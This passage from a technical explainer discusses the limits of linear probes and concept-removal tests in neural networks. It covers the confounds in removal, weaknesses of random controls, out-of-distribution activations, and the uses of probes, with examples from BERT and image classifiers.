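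Across six labels, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the label's information harmed performance, though six cases are too few to establish a rule. The results also depend on the input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases start or end lowered its accuracy by about a percentage point. They altered the last layer's vectors, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

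At checkpoint 4 of the small network, the experimenter can work out the effect without any images. Removing a direction u of length 1 from the activations h changes the ten class scores by

−(u · h) Wu

where W holds the weights of the final layer. If Wu = 0, the removal changes nothing, as in the earlier example of a blur that is easy to detect but does not affect the scores. At earlier checkpoints the following layers are nonlinear, so the experimenter has to run them.

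### Why removal can mislead

The removed directions may contain information besides the label. Suppose blur weakens a unit that responds to fur, and the network uses that unit to recognise dogs. Removing the blur directions then removes part of the fur signal, and dogs become harder to classify even if the network doesn't use blur itself. Using equal numbers of every class and transformation prevents correlation between those two labels, but it doesn't prevent this overlap.

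Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) attribute the problem to the probe in *Probing classifiers are unreliable for concept removal and detection*. Even when a label's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, a trained probe tends to use correlated features too. Removing the probe's directions can therefore delete features that the task needs while leaving some information about the label. LDA has the same weakness in the two-unit example, where its direction includes unit 2 even though blur does not affect that unit on average.

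Elazar and colleagues checked for such damage by giving the correct label back as an extra input and retraining the output layer. Word accuracy rose from 62% to 97% for the 12 parts of speech. For grammatical relations it rose only from 7% to 74%, so the procedure had removed other useful information. Even full recovery would not prove that the procedure removed only the label, because retraining alone can raise accuracy by 3–4 points.

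The random control matches the number of directions removed but not the amount of variation. If the label lies along directions where the activations vary a lot, removing those directions changes the activations more than the control does, and may do more damage for that reason alone. A fairer control would use random directions with a similar total variance.

A network can also recover a label after its removal, because the procedure stops when linear probes fail and the later layers are nonlinear. In the earlier example of a unit that tracks tilt, plain and rotated photographs have the same mean activation, so the procedure has nothing to remove. A later layer can still compute the absolute value of the tilt and use it. Other routes through the network may also carry the label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units both copy the input and the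 output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit alone to zero doesn't change the output, even though the output depends entirely on the pair. Fitting new probes at the later layers after the removal would reveal a label that has come back.

Removing a direction from a layer's activations may produce values unlike any the later layers received in training. For example, if two units follow a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, their activations are never negative, but removing the direction (1, 1) from the activations (0, 2) gives (−1, 1). Any drop in accuracy may then be due to the unfamiliar values rather than the lost information. A gentler test would replace the component of a blurred photograph's activations along the blur direction with the component from the unblurred version of the same photograph. The result is closer to activations that occur normally, and the experimenter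 can check whether the class scores move towards those of the unblurred photograph.

### What probes are good for

Removal tests are slow and hard to interpret, whereas a linear probe needs only recorded activations and a quick fit. Probing every label at every layer is therefore a quick way to decide what to test further. Elazar and colleagues treat their removal method as an extension of probing, worth running only when a probe can predict the label. Probes that use the same images, number of activations and floors at each layer can also show where a label becomes easier or harder to predict, which is useful even if nobody yet knows how the network uses the label.

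Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that anything a network communicates through a linear step must be linearly readable just before it, which is a reason to use linear probes near a linear output layer. They trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output layer to do modular division, in which whole numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. In some runs the network was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. For an ordinary image classifier, the argument applies to the class at the last hidden layer but not to the transformation, which the output layer doesn't need.

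Probes can also suggest where to intervene. After finding coarse rotation information in layer 8 of the image encoders, Wang and colleagues trained a small decoder to extract it and gave the result to the models as text. This improved all three models on each of eight rotation tasks, with average gains of 8–13 points, without changing the models' weights. The gains show that the decoder's output was accurate enough to help, but not how much of the information the models were using before.

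At checkpoint 4 of the small network, Wδ is the average change that blurring causes in each of the ten class scores, where δ is the difference between the plain and blurred means. If this change is large for "cat" and close to zero for the other classes, adding δ to the activations of plain photographs should push the network's answers towards "cat", which we can test.
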